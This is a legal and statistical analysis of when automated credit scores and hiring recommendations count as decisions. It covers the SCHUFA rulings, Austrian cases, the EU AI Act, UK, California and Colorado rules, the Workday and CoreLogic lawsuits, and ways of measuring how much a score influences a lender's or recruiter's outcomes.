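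For the 20 people with adequate scores, SCHUFA's own records would be a good start, since it is hard to blame a refusal on a score the bank would normally accept. For the others, SCHUFA would need evidence from the bank. A letter in which the bank gives a different reason, such as an income too low for the instalments, might be enough to undermine the presumption. Records of loans to people with similarly low scores would be stronger evidence, because they would show that the bank sometimes lends despite a low score.

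Judges should be wary of what the bank tells them, though. PayTechLaw warns lenders that using a score as a knock-out criterion risks bringing them under Article 22, which would require them to inform applicants and let them object. It advises lenders who want to avoid this to document an overall assessment in which the score plays only a supporting role. A bank therefore has a legal reason to describe its review as balanced, and that description also helps the agency. Case records and figures on past applications are better evidence than such a description, particularly one the bank wrote after the claim arrived.

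How soon a refusal must follow the score will probably depend on the product. When a refusal comes a few minutes after a credit check, little else could have caused it. A mortgage lender may spend three weeks reading contracts and valuing the house before it refuses, and by then the score is one of many things it has seen.

### What a successful claimant gets

If the Dresden court finds that the scores did affect the claimants, SCHUFA's 2023 letters were not good enough. They listed the data types and rated each on a scale from two plus signs down into minus signs. The Federal Court of Justice requires SCHUFA to explain the criteria for these ratings and how it weighs the data types against each other. SCHUFA must also address obvious questions, such as why the figures it sent to a single bank varied widely.

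The judges followed the CJEU's Dun & Bradstreet judgment on how far the explanation must go and how to treat trade secrets. They rejected SCHUFA's general claim that explaining the weights would reveal a trade secret. But the claimants have no right under the GDPR to learn how scientifically robust the scoring model is. They also have to reword two of their requests, because the judges found the terms "most strongly" and "informative value" too vague.

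SCHUFA therefore won all four appeals but lost several of its main arguments. The cases concern its old scoring method, which Bergmann reports is due to disappear by the end of 2028. Since March 2026, SCHUFA has been introducing a new score with twelve published criteria. Publishing the criteria addresses much of the dispute about explanations, but it does not show whether a particular bank refused a customer because of the score, so the presumption will matter for the new score as well.

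### Must a refusal come first?

Hubrig welcomes the presumption but calls the requirement of an actual effect a fatal step, because people can see how they were scored only after they have lost the loan or the flat. In her view, this reduces the right of access from a means of controlling one's own data to a tool for limiting damage.

The GDPR's wording gives her some support. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to learn the "envisaged consequences" of automated decision-making, which sounds like something that has yet to happen. The same phrase appears in Articles 13 and 14, which oblige controllers to inform people when they collect the data or soon after obtaining it. No bank has refused anybody at that point, so if those duties depended on an actual refusal, an agency could never fulfil them on time.

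The purpose of the right to an explanation supports the opposite conclusion. In Dun & Bradstreet, the CJEU reasoned that an explanation is meant to help a person contest a decision. Someone whom no company has turned down has nothing to contest yet. They can still find out what data SCHUFA holds about them and have errors corrected, since those rights do not depend on Article 22.

The Federal Court of Justice has the better argument for requests made after the event, the question it had to decide, but its reading is hard to extend to the duties to inform people beforehand. An agency that sells scores for consumer lending knows that some lenders will rely on them, even if it cannot say which applicants those lenders will refuse, and it can tell people so in advance. The ruling also leaves out people who want to understand their score before applying for a mortgage, when an explanation might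 help most.

### Austria: one decision, one person

Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, reached a similar position in its leading case (Ro 2021/04/0010) on 21 December 2023, two weeks after the SCHUFA judgment. The Austrian public employment service wanted to calculate job seekers' chances of finding work, and its advisers were to use the results when deciding what support to offer. The court applied the CJEU's test even though the same organisation would both calculate the chances and decide on support, so the test does not require a second company.

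On 11 June 2026 the court explained what a finding of influence requires. A man had asked a credit agency for information in April 2021. The lower court found that a mail-order company had looked up his credit score on 14 April 2019. Such companies check scores before they let customers pay by invoice or in instalments, and a bad score could lead to an automatic refusal. The lower court thought this was enough, because the score was generally a decisive factor in how such a company proceeded.

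In its appeal, the agency asked whether it was enough to have favoured an automated decision "somehow, somewhere, sometime, perhaps". The Verwaltungsgerichtshof held that it was not, because the right of access concerns the score behind a specific decision. The lower court had made no findings about any such decision or its effect on the man, and a general statement about how important scores are to retailers could not replace those findings. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof annulled the lower court's ruling, noting that it had already held in December 2025 that the "mere possibility" of an effect was not enough.

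The German presumption would probably not have saved this claim, because it requires an adverse decision and the lower court had not found one. Both countries' highest courts thus reject the Leipzig court's abstract-risk approach. They differ more in who must investigate the facts. A German civil court works largely with what the parties put before it, so it needs rules about who must prove what. Austrian authorities and administrative courts must investigate the facts themselves, and they can ask the mail-order company what it did, though it may no longer have a record from 2019.

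The sequence of events was much clearer in a more recent case before Austria's data protection authority. An energy supplier, go green energy, refused a customer within about a minute (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025). In August 2024, the privacy organisation noyb filed a complaint on the customer's behalf against both the supplier and the credit agency KSV1870, alleging a breach of Article 22.

A minute is too short for an employee to have studied the application, so the speed is good evidence that the supplier's refusal was automated. It is weaker evidence that the score determined the result, because the supplier's software might also have checked just as quickly for unpaid bills or an address outside its area. To tell these possibilities apart, an authority needs to know what rule the software applied.

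Naming both companies makes that easier. The agency can explain the score, the supplier can explain the rule, and the customer does not have to guess which of them made the decision. The German claimants who sued only SCHUFA had to prove what a bank had done, although the bank was not a party to the case.

### Changing the exceptions

Legislators have instead turned to exceptions. Germany has created a new exception to Article 22's prohibition, and the EU is considering a wider one. An exception applies only once there is a decision, so neither settles how heavy reliance must be, but both could make that question less important for an agency.

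The German exception, section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, has been in force since 20 November 2026 and uses the exception for decisions that national law authorises. An earlier attempt stalled when the governing coalition broke up. The new coalition's parliamentary groups then attached the provision to a consumer credit bill. That bill was meant to implement an EU directive whose deadline had passed in November 2025, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026).

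The digital industry association Bitkom (2026) supported creating legal certainty after the SCHUFA judgment but thought the February 2026 draft failed to do so. It objected especially to an absolute ban on using address data. Such a ban is much easier to enforce than a test of influence, because an inspector can check whether an agency's model uses addresses without asking any bank how it treats the result.

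If the exception in section 37a is valid, an agency that meets its conditions for every score it sends out no longer has to guess which scores will lead to a refusal. PayTechLaw left open whether the planned section would satisfy EU law, and the Wiesbaden court had serious doubts about the older German provision on scoring.

The October judgments remain relevant under Section 37a. The Federal Court of Justice held that the right to an explanation does not depend on whether the automated decision was lawful. A refused applicant can therefore use the presumption to obtain an explanation even from an agency that complies fully with the new section. But orders like those from Leipzig and Bamberg, which stopped automated scoring altogether, will be harder to get.

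The EU proposal in the Digital Omnibus would loosen the contract exception. The version before the Council in May 2026 would remove the objection that an employee could have made the decision instead. Banks and phone companies would benefit most directly because they conclude the contracts.

It is less clear whether a credit agency could use the same exception, because it has no contract with the applicant. Article 22 refers to a contract between the person and "a data controller", so an agency might argue that the bank's loan agreement qualifies. A court could reply that the bank may need some assessment of the applicant but does not need this agency's automated score. Talks on the final text have not begun, so agencies cannot yet rely on the change.

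## Where do other laws draw the line between advice and decision?

Article 22 contains no threshold of influence, so the CJEU had to derive one from the word "decision" and the requirement of a significant effect. Legislators in the EU, the UK, California and Colorado have since written thresholds into law. The EU's AI Act and Colorado's new statute base theirs on how much a system affects the outcome, while the UK and California base theirs on how much a human contributed. These two tests can give different results. For example, a recruiter who studies every CV and nearly always ends up agreeing with the software has contributed a good deal, but the software may still have determined most of the outcomes.

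### Influence on the outcome

The EU's 2024 AI Act imposes its strictest product rules on "high-risk" systems, including those that assess creditworthiness or filter job applications. Article 6(3), as reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 6*, exempts a system in these fields if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". Recital 53 explains that a system without material influence does not affect the substance, and therefore the outcome, of a decision, whether a human or a machine makes it.

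The system must also be limited to performing a narrow procedural task, improving the result of completed human work, detecting departures from earlier patterns of decisions, or doing preparatory work for an assessment. In chain B, a tool that copies dates and job titles from CVs into a table could qualify, but the product that grades candidates from one to ten could not, because under the same article a system that profiles people is always high-risk. A credit score is also profiling, so the German credit agencies' old argument that a score only prepares a decision would fail under the AI Act, regardless of how closely banks follow the score.

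The company that develops the system (the application developer in chain B) must apply this test before the product goes on the market, based on what the product is for. The Act has separate rules for the makers of general-purpose models. This approach avoids the main practical complaint about the SCHUFA test, that a developer's legal position depends on how each customer later behaves. The disadvantage is that a grading product remains high-risk even if every recruiter ignores the grades.

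The Commission's guidelines call for a narrow reading of the exemption. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), human involvement may help to show that a system's task is narrow or preparatory, but a developer cannot avoid the high-risk category just by requiring it. A clause telling recruiters to decide for themselves would not be enough. Airia's *EU AI Act Part 3*, a software vendor's commentary, adds that a minor component loses the exemption if it belongs to a larger system whose combined outputs materially influence a decision. It says the guidelines apply this rule to AI agents that work together. Without such a rule, a developer could split the grading product into five small steps and claim an exemption for each.

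None of this applies yet. The European Parliament and Council amended the Act through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which is separate from the proposed changes to the GDPR. For systems in listed fields such as hiring and credit, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 6* gives a starting date of 2 December 2027.

Colorado's law contains almost the same phrase. It covers automated technology that processes personal data and that companies use to "materially influence" a "consequential decision". National Law Review paraphrases "materially influence" as playing a meaningful role in the decision. The law, SB 26-189, replaced a broad AI statute that the state passed in 2024 and that never took effect. The governor signed SB 26-189 on 14 May 2026, and it will cover decisions from 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's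 *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (May 2026).

A meaningful role is probably a lower threshold than a determining one. A lender that weighs a score as one of ten factors might come under Colorado's law, even though the score would not be a decision under the SCHUFA test. But the consequences in Colorado are also milder, because the statute has no prohibition comparable to Article 22's. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) lists its requirements as disclosures to consumers, explanations after an adverse outcome, a right to correction and meaningful human review. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that the new law drops the duty of reasonable care that the 2024 statute would have placed on developers and deployers. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the new law, with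 penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. A low threshold is easier to defend when a company that crosses it must provide a notice and an explanation than when its product becomes unlawful unless an exception applies.

Colorado also divides the work between the companies. The deployer deals with the consumer, and the developer must tell the deployer about the technology's intended uses and the types of data involved, as Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes. According to the commentary on datenrecht.ch, banks could be expected to arrange something similar by contract, but in Colorado the developer cannot refuse. This may not close the gap in explanations, because a candidate in chain B who got a three wants to know what lowered the grade, and an employer can't work that out from a general description of the product's purpose and data.

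### What the human contributed

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision counts as solely automated when there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Davis and Schwemer had objected that a similar standard in European guidelines had no basis in the GDPR's text, but the UK standard is part of the statute.

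The new provisions took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a change from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system built on safeguards. The controller must tell people about such decisions and provide the same three safeguards as under the GDPR, including human intervention on request. Tighter rules remain for sensitive data.

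*Rethinking creative fairness under the UK's new automated decision-making rules* explains that deciding whether human involvement is meaningful requires considering, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The influence of profiling is therefore evidence of whether the involvement was meaningful. If a bank employee has only a score and a name, the decision rests almost entirely on profiling, and it is hard to see what the employee could have added. *Part 5 Data protection and privacy*, the relevant part of the Act, also allows ministers to specify by regulation cases in which human involvement does or does not count as meaningful. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, opened a consultation on guidance on 31 March 2026.

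The Act leaves open which step is the decision. If a bank employee really considers the application, the refusal falls outside these rules, but the credit score stays within them if it is a decision in itself. UK courts may consider the SCHUFA judgment but are not bound by it, because the CJEU gave it after the UK had left the EU's legal order. An applicant could still argue for the CJEU's reading, because the new wording does not exclude it.

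The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) came closer to the SCHUFA test in an earlier draft, then moved away from it. That draft covered technology that would execute a decision, replace human decision-making or "substantially facilitate" it. Its example was a score that a human reviewer uses as a primary factor in a significant decision, which is roughly how the lenders in the SCHUFA case used scores.

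The agency narrowed the definition in 2025. The final rules cover technology that handles personal data and uses computation to "replace human decisionmaking or substantially replace human decisionmaking" (quoted in Faegre Drinker, 2025). To "substantially replace" means to use the output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Ogletree Deakins, a law firm that advises employers, calls this the "human involvement" exception and notes that it exempts a company from the notices and opt-outs the rules otherwise require.

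These duties begin on 1 January 2027 and apply to larger businesses, such as those with annual revenue above 25 million dollars, according to Wilson Elser's *California's ADMT Regulations*. The CPPA confirms in *FSOR Appendix B*, its replies to public comments, that the duties fall on the business that uses the technology to make a significant decision. A company that only sells a score to a lender does not take on these duties just because the lender relies on the score.

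| Law | What counts | At which step | Who has the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, as read in SCHUFA | How strongly the recipient draws on the score | Calculating the score, judged by its later use | The controller that calculates it |
| EU AI Act, Article 6(3) | Whether the system's intended task could materially influence the outcome | Design, before the product goes on the market | The company that develops the system |
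| UK, Article 22A | Whether a human has meaningful involvement | Taking the decision | The controller |
| California privacy rules | Whether a competent person reviews the output and can change the result | Using the output to decide | The business that uses the technology |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Whether the technology materially influences a consequential decision | The decision about the consumer | The deployer towards the consumer, the developer towards the deployer |

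Suppose the recruiter in chain B spends four minutes on each CV, understands the grades and may override them, and still rejects 95 of the 100 candidates with a grade of four or lower. California's rules would probably not apply, because a competent person with authority reviewed each case, and the UK's probably wouldn't either. Colorado's law probably would apply, and the product was already high-risk under the AI Act before the recruiter used it. The SCHUFA test does not immediately settle the case, because the recruiter might have rejected the same people without the grades.

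The advantage of a rule about the quality of human review is that an employer can comply with it by training staff and giving them time. The employer can't so easily control how often a well-trained recruiter agrees with the software. The weakness is that a recruiter can review carefully and still be heavily influenced by the software, and these rules don't address how often that happens.

### A vendor as the employer's agent

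None of the four laws makes an upstream company liable for a customer's discrimination. In the United States, plaintiffs have tried to hold such companies liable under older civil rights statutes.

Derek Mobley applied for more than a hundred jobs with companies that screened applicants through Workday, a maker of human resources software. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) recounts that all of them rejected him, often within minutes. Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, sued Workday, but not the employers, in February 2023. Federal employment discrimination law mainly binds employers, but its definition of an employer includes "any agent" of an employer. An agent in this legal sense, which is unrelated to AI agents, acts on someone else's behalf and under their control.

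In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court for Northern California dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination but let his disparate impact claims proceed. Disparate impact means that a practice disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification, regardless of intent. On the facts Mobley alleged, she found that the software was "not simply implementing in a rote way the criteria that employers set forth" but was taking part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. By contrast, if an employer used a spreadsheet program to sort workers by birth date and filter out everyone over forty, the program's maker would not be the employer's agent.

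Chang develops this contrast into a test of "decisional weight". The vendor is an agent if recruiters can reject its recommendation but almost never do, and is not an agent if they treat the recommendation as one input among several. A company that only publishes a model's weights is not an agent either, because no employer has delegated anything to it. Apart from this exclusion for publishers, the test closely resembles the one in SCHUFA, although Chang derives it from US agency law.

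Agency law requires an agent to be under the principal's control, an issue the CJEU did not face. An employer cannot inspect a vendor's scoring rules or supervise them as they run, which suggests that it has very little control. Chang answers that the law requires only a right of control, and that employers keep one because they can override results, reconfigure features, switch them off or end the contract. That is a reasonable reading, but it is in tension with the idea of decisional weight, because the more an employer adjusts and overrides the software, the clearer its control becomes and the less the software determines the outcome.

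California's civil rights regulations, which are separate from its privacy rules, now avoid some of this difficulty. Since October 2025, they have treated anyone who performs a traditional employer function on the employer's behalf, including through an automated system, as an agent. The regulations, Judge Lin's orders and the complaint by Mobley's lawyers all support the theory, and Chang considers their agreement strong evidence for it. But the three are hardly independent, as Chang describes them, because the regulators finished their text after the judge's order and Mobley's lawyers are paid to argue for the theory.

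In May 2025 Judge Lin provisionally allowed applicants over forty to join the age claim as a group. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, she reasoned that common evidence could show whether Workday's system disadvantaged older applicants, regardless of how much weight each employer gave its recommendations. She described the injury as having to compete on unequal terms because of those recommendations. An applicant can suffer that injury even at a company whose recruiters often disagree with them.

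Workday has since lost its attempt to remove the claims under California law in June 2026 and its request for an immediate appeal in July, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The court must now decide whether the case can continue as a group action. On 10 November 2026 Workday opposed the plaintiffs' request to certify nationwide classes and asked Judge Lin to dissolve the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). No court has yet found that Workday was anyone's agent or that its software discriminated.

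Workday argues that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court would have to assess agency job by job. It says customers choose whether to enable the disputed features and how to configure them, and that nothing shows the software scored most of the 15,000. It also points to the plaintiffs' own declarations, which report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not.

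That last comparison is weak evidence about influence. If 200 people apply for one vacancy, 199 will get a rejection or hear nothing, with or without scoring software, though the software might still change which 199. The objection that many applicants may never have received a score is much stronger, since a score that was never produced cannot have influenced anyone.

The SCHUFA test would produce a more fragmented result on these facts because the answer could differ between employers. A rejection within minutes, before anyone opened the file, suggests that the employer drew strongly on the software's output, which would then count as a decision. Under the German and Austrian rulings, each applicant would need a refusal linked to a score, though the German presumption would help anyone who could document both. Workday's demand for a job-by-job inquiry fits that approach better than it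 fits Judge Lin's.

Even an applicant who succeeded would face the question of whether Workday is a controller or a processor, which only handles data for each employer. If it is a processor, the Article 22 duties fall on the employer, even though the software's output determined the rejection. Under US law, by contrast, Workday can be liable because it acts on the employer's behalf.

The results differ mainly because the laws protect people against different things. Article 22 gives a person rights regarding decisions about them, so it matters whether the output settled that person's case. Disparate impact law concerns a practice's effect on a group, so a recommendation that slightly lowers the chances of thousands of older applicants can be unlawful even if it determines few individual rejections.

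### The landlord's settings

In a housing case, another court reached a result much less favourable to the people affected. Carmen Arroyo wanted to move to a larger flat in her Connecticut building so that her son Mikhail, who had suffered a brain injury, could live with her. The property manager, WinnResidential, screened him with CrimSAFE, a product from CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions. CrimSAFE returned "Record(s) Found", and the manager rejected him in April 2016. The record was a pending shoplifting charge in Pennsylvania, which was withdrawn a year later.

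Arroyo and a local fair housing organisation sued CoreLogic, arguing that rejections based on criminal records disproportionately exclude Hispanic and African American applicants. In July 2023, after a trial, the district court ruled that CoreLogic was not subject to the Fair Housing Act because landlords, not CoreLogic, decided whom to accept. The US government intervened in the appeal to object to this reasoning. It conceded that CoreLogic's lack of control over the final decision was relevant, but argued that this did not exempt a screening company from the Act (Law360, 2023).

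In *Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions*, decided on 20 February 2026, the Second Circuit agreed with the government that the Fair Housing Act excludes no category of defendant, but still ruled for CoreLogic. A company that does not make the final decision can be liable if it proximately caused the denial of housing. This requires a direct relation between the conduct and the harm, and the judges limited liability to harm at the "first step" after the conduct. It is not enough that the harm was foreseeable.

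CoreLogic's conduct failed this test because the landlord had made so many choices. WinnResidential selected which types of offence CrimSAFE would look for and how far back it would search. It decided which employees could see the full record, and it withheld the details from on-site staff because it worried their commissions might affect their judgement. The report included a default instruction for the landlord to verify that the records applied and to follow its own policies. The judges concluded that the landlord's discretionary choices, not CoreLogic's product, had led to the rejection.

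On reliance alone, SCHUFA's test would give the opposite result. The on-site employee saw only that records existed, did not verify them, and told Arroyo that her son's application had failed. WinnResidential later said it did not know the facts behind such findings because it had "trust" in CoreLogic's reports. The report also contained a line headed "lease decision". On these facts, the CJEU would have had little difficulty finding that the landlord drew strongly on the output.

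It is less clear that the decision would have been CoreLogic's, because SCHUFA designed its own score, while CrimSAFE applied criteria that the landlord had picked from a menu. Under the GDPR, the landlord would be a strong candidate for controller of that screening, and Article 22 could apply to the landlord directly, since no human assessed the case before the initial refusal. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership raised the same problem about lenders who set a score's parameters. In SCHUFA's case, the agency supplied both the judgement and the calculation, so the CJEU did not have to distinguish a recipient who follows someone else's judgement from one who uses a supplier's software to apply its own rules.

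That distinction also explains much of the difference between CoreLogic and the early rulings in Mobley. Judge Lin considered allegations that Workday's software contributed its own criteria, whereas the Second Circuit had trial findings that CoreLogic's filters applied the landlord's criteria. The statutes also differ, and a ruling from the Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, does not bind a court in California.

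The first-step rule is harder to apply than the judgment suggests, because the answer depends on which conduct one starts from. The Second Circuit started from CoreLogic's provision of the platform, so the landlord's later configuration counted as an intervening choice. If one starts from the report about Mikhail, the configuration was already in place, and all that followed was an employee reading "Record(s) Found" and saying no. The judges' emphasis on whose policies CrimSAFE applied is a better reason for the result than the number of steps. That reasoning would not protect a supplier whose product applied the supplier's own criteria.

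### A biased report inside one company

Arroyo's last argument relied on *Staub v. Proctor Hospital*, a 2011 US Supreme Court case. Vincent Staub worked at a hospital and served in the army reserve. A supervisor who resented his military duties made false complaints about him. The hospital's vice president of human resources, who did not share the hostility, believed the complaints and fired him.

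The Supreme Court held that the hospital could be liable under a law that protects members of the armed forces if the supervisor acted out of bias, intended the dismissal and proximately caused it. Lawyers call this the "cat's paw" theory, after a fable in which a monkey persuades a cat to pull chestnuts out of a fire. The vice president's own judgement did not automatically break the causal link between the supervisor's bias and the dismissal. Even after an independent investigation, the biased report would remain a causal factor if the investigator took it into account without establishing that the dismissal was entirely justified apart from the supervisor's recommendation.

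The plaintiff in Staub would have no claim under SCHUFA's test, because humans wrote the complaints and Article 22 covers only automated processing. If a score took the supervisor's place, the CJEU would require the vice president to have drawn strongly on it. Staub requires only that the input be one proximate cause among others, so the employer could be liable for a report that influenced the dismissal without determining it. Having a reviewer consider the case does not protect the employer unless the reviewer finds sufficient reasons for the dismissal that are independent of the report. A recruiter who reads a CV with a grade of three already on the screen might satisfy California's privacy rules and still fall short of this standard.

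The supervisor and the vice president both worked for the hospital, so the Supreme Court only had to attribute the supervisor's bias to their common employer. It did not hold an outside supplier responsible for a customer's decision. For Arroyo to succeed, the theory would also have had to make CoreLogic responsible for the landlord's decision.

The Second Circuit rejected the argument because CoreLogic had supplied accurate information according to the landlord's own criteria, and the landlord was not a "mere conduit" for CoreLogic's policies. The court said the theory applies when the decision-maker does not exercise independent judgement. That is narrower than the passages it quotes from Staub, in which judgement alone does not break the link between a biased input and the decision. Chang cites Staub for the broader proposition that a biased input remains actionable even when a human ratifies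 it. That proposition is easiest to apply against the employer that used the input.

A plaintiff who relies on Staub against software would also have trouble proving intent. Staub's supervisor wanted to get rid of him, but a grade has no motive, so the plaintiff would have to show that a person who designed or configured the system was hostile. Mobley and Arroyo avoided that problem by alleging disparate impact, which requires no proof of intent, but each still had to connect the supplier to the refusal.

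## How could determinative influence be measured?

The recruiter in chain B rejected 95 of the 100 candidates with low grades. Whether the recruiter was following the software depends on what the recruiter would have done if those candidates had received a different grade, or no grade.

The simplest statistic is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which the final decision matches what the upstream output pointed to. For a credit score, let $S_i = 1$ if the score of applicant $i$ points to refusal and $S_i = 0$ if it points to approval. Let $D_i = 1$ if the lender refuses and $D_i = 0$ if it lends. For $n$ applicants,

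$$\text{agreement rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[D_i = S_i]$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false. The override rate is one minus the agreement rate. A lender can calculate both from its ordinary records.

Counterfactual influence is the share of cases in which the final decision would have been different had the upstream output been absent or different:

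$$\text{counterfactual influence} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[D_i(\text{actual}) \neq D_i(\text{alternative})]$$

Here $D_i(\text{actual})$ is the decision the lender makes with the real score, and $D_i(\text{alternative})$ is the one it would have made with a different score or no score. This number cannot be calculated from ordinary records, because each applicant gets only one decision.

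A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, shows how far the rate of agreement with a recommendation can differ from the recommendation's effect. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed hearings at which a judge either required cash bail or released the person without a deposit. The judge saw a risk assessment tool's recommendation in a random selection of cases, and the researchers worked out what it would have been in the rest. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation 75.5 per cent of the time when the judge had seen it and 69.9 per cent when the judge had not, so most of the agreement would have occurred without the tool.

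The override rate, which is how often reviewers reject or correct a model's output, is just as hard to interpret. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends checking it, but warns that a high rate is not necessarily a sign of good oversight. For example, a reviewer who reverses every tenth file without reading it has an override rate of 10 per cent. The paper therefore also recommends looking at the reasons for rejections, the time reviewers spend and individual cases.

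### Two lenders with identical records

Suppose two lenders each receive 1,000 applications. Each refuses 291 of the 300 applicants with low scores and approves 630 of the 700 with high scores. The decision matches the score for 291 + 630 = 921 applicants, so the agreement rate is 92.1 per cent and the override rate is 7.9 per cent.

Each lender then runs a trial with another 1,000 applicants who have the same mix of scores. The agency calculates the scores but does not show them to the lender.

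| | With scores, both lenders | Without scores, lender 1 | Without scores, lender 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals among 300 low scorers | 291 | 240 | 90 |
| Refusals among 700 high scorers | 70 | 84 | 210 |
| Agreement with the score | 92.1% | 85.6% | 58.0% |
| Fewest outcomes the scores changed | | 65 | 341 |
| Most outcomes the scores could have changed | | 223 | 499 |

For lender 1, the scores raised refusals in the low group by 51 and reduced them in the high group by 14, so they changed at least 65 outcomes. For lender 2, the differences were 201 and 140, so the scores changed at least 341 outcomes. Without scores, lender 2 refused 30 per cent of each group, so its own assessments were unrelated to the agency's, while lender 1's were already mostly similar to them.

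Both lenders refuse 97 per cent of low scorers when they have the scores, so both fit the Wiesbaden court's finding, on which the CJEU relied, that an insufficient score leads to refusal "in almost all cases". But the scores changed at least 341 outcomes at lender 2 and at most 223 at lender 1.

The figures 65 and 341 are lower bounds because the trial measures only the net change in each group. Lender 1 refused 14 fewer high scorers when it had the scores. It may have accepted 14 people it would otherwise have refused and decided the rest the same way. Or it may have accepted 84 people it would otherwise have refused and refused 70 it would otherwise have accepted, which also gives a net difference of 14 but changes 154 outcomes. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024) explains that even a randomised trial cannot show which of these happened, because nobody observes the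 same person under both conditions.

The limits in the table follow from a standard result in probability, the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. If a group has $m$ members, and the lender refuses $r$ of them with scores and $q$ without, the number of changed outcomes lies between

$$|r-q| \quad\text{and}\quad \min(r+q,\; 2m-r-q)$$

For lender 1's low scorers, that is between 51 and 69. A real trial would add a margin of error, because two random samples of applicants differ by chance.

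The minimum is the true number if low scores only ever move the lender towards refusing and high scores towards lending. That is plausible for most applicants but not all. A low score might make an employee study a file closely and find a good reason to lend. A high score might let the employee spend less time on the applicant's payment history and more on the collateral, and so find a reason to refuse.

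More detailed records can raise the minimum. *What's the Harm?* (2022) derives such limits by applying the bounds separately to people with different characteristics. Suppose half of lender 1's 700 high scorers are employees and half are self-employed. With scores, the lender refuses 20 employees and 50 self-employed people. Without scores, it refuses 60 and 24. The totals are still 70 and 84, but the minimum number of changed outcomes in this group rises from 14 to 40 + 26 = 66. A lender that publishes only overall totals can therefore make its scores look less influential than they are.

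The trial can also be used to estimate how many individual refusals were due to the score. Of the 291 low scorers whom lender 1 refused, between 51 and 60 (18 to 21 per cent) would have got the loan without the score. At lender 2, the figure is between 201 and 210 (69 to 72 per cent). A court that asks whether the score more probably than not changed a low scorer's result would answer no for lender 1 and yes for lender 2, unless it knew more about the applicant.

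### Withholding a score or reversing it

The trial compared the real score with no score. Another trial could compare the real score with the opposite score, showing the lender a high score for someone who has a low one, and vice versa. The two comparisons can give very different results for the same lender.

Suppose lender 1's software sorts applications by score and employees rarely look at the result. If the scores were reversed, the lender would treat low scorers as high scorers and vice versa. It would refuse about 10 per cent of the 300 low scorers (30 instead of 291) and about 97 per cent of the 700 high scorers (679 instead of 70), so at least 261 + 609 = 870 outcomes would change. Reversing the scores therefore gives a counterfactual influence of at least 87 per cent, compared with at least 6.5 per cent for withholding them. The results differ because employees assess applications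 themselves when there is no score, and mostly reach the same results, but do nothing to stop a wrong score.

Withholding a score can also have a larger effect than reversing it. A bank's rules might forbid lending without a score on file, even though its employees decide entirely from payslips and bank statements. Withholding the scores would then stop every loan, while reversing them would change nothing.

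Neither the CJEU nor the German courts have said which comparison they mean. The CJEU inferred the "determining role" from how often banks refuse applicants with insufficient scores, without asking what those banks would have done otherwise. Reversal fits the phrase "draws strongly" better, because it measures how the bank uses the score. Withholding also measures how well the bank could decide without one, but having competent employees does not make a bank rely on its scores any less if those employees never open the file.

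Withholding the score is a suitable test for some compensation claims, which depend on what would have happened without the breach. If the agency was not allowed to score the applicant at all, the natural comparison is with a decision made without a score. But if the agency based the score on someone else's unpaid bills, the comparison is with a decision made using the correct score, which might be only slightly higher.

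Withholding scores is easier in practice than reversing them. Reversing scores in real lending would give the lender false information, leading it to lend to people who cannot repay and refuse people who can. A lender could use old or invented applications instead, although employees may take more care when they know they are in a test. If software applies a fixed cut-off, no trial is needed, because someone can rerun the rule with a different score.

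*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) compares a recommendation to an instrument in statistics, something that pushes people towards a choice without forcing it. Under some assumptions about how people respond, researchers can use this approach to separate decisions that comply with the recommendation from decisions people make for themselves. A court would want to know something close to this, but the distinction is reliable only if the assumptions hold.

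Trials also differ in what they randomise. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) classifies them by whether they assign the tool to individual cases, to decision-makers or to groups of decision-makers, or have each person work both with and without it in a random order. The choice matters because a tool's effect may change as people get used to it. An employee who has seen thousands of scores may guess a missing one, so withholding it for a single case would seem to make little difference. An employee who has forgotten how to assess an application without a score might do much worse for a few weeks and then recover. A short trial therefore does not show how the lender would decide if it had never bought scores.

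### When two models both reject

Suppose that in chain B one model grades the CV, a second checks it for gaps, and the software rejects the candidate if either result is bad. If both are bad, the software would still reject the candidate with either one removed. Lawyers call something a but-for cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. Neither output is a but-for cause here, although together they fully explain the rejection. This is over-determination, and it means that counterfactual influence is zero for each model taken alone.

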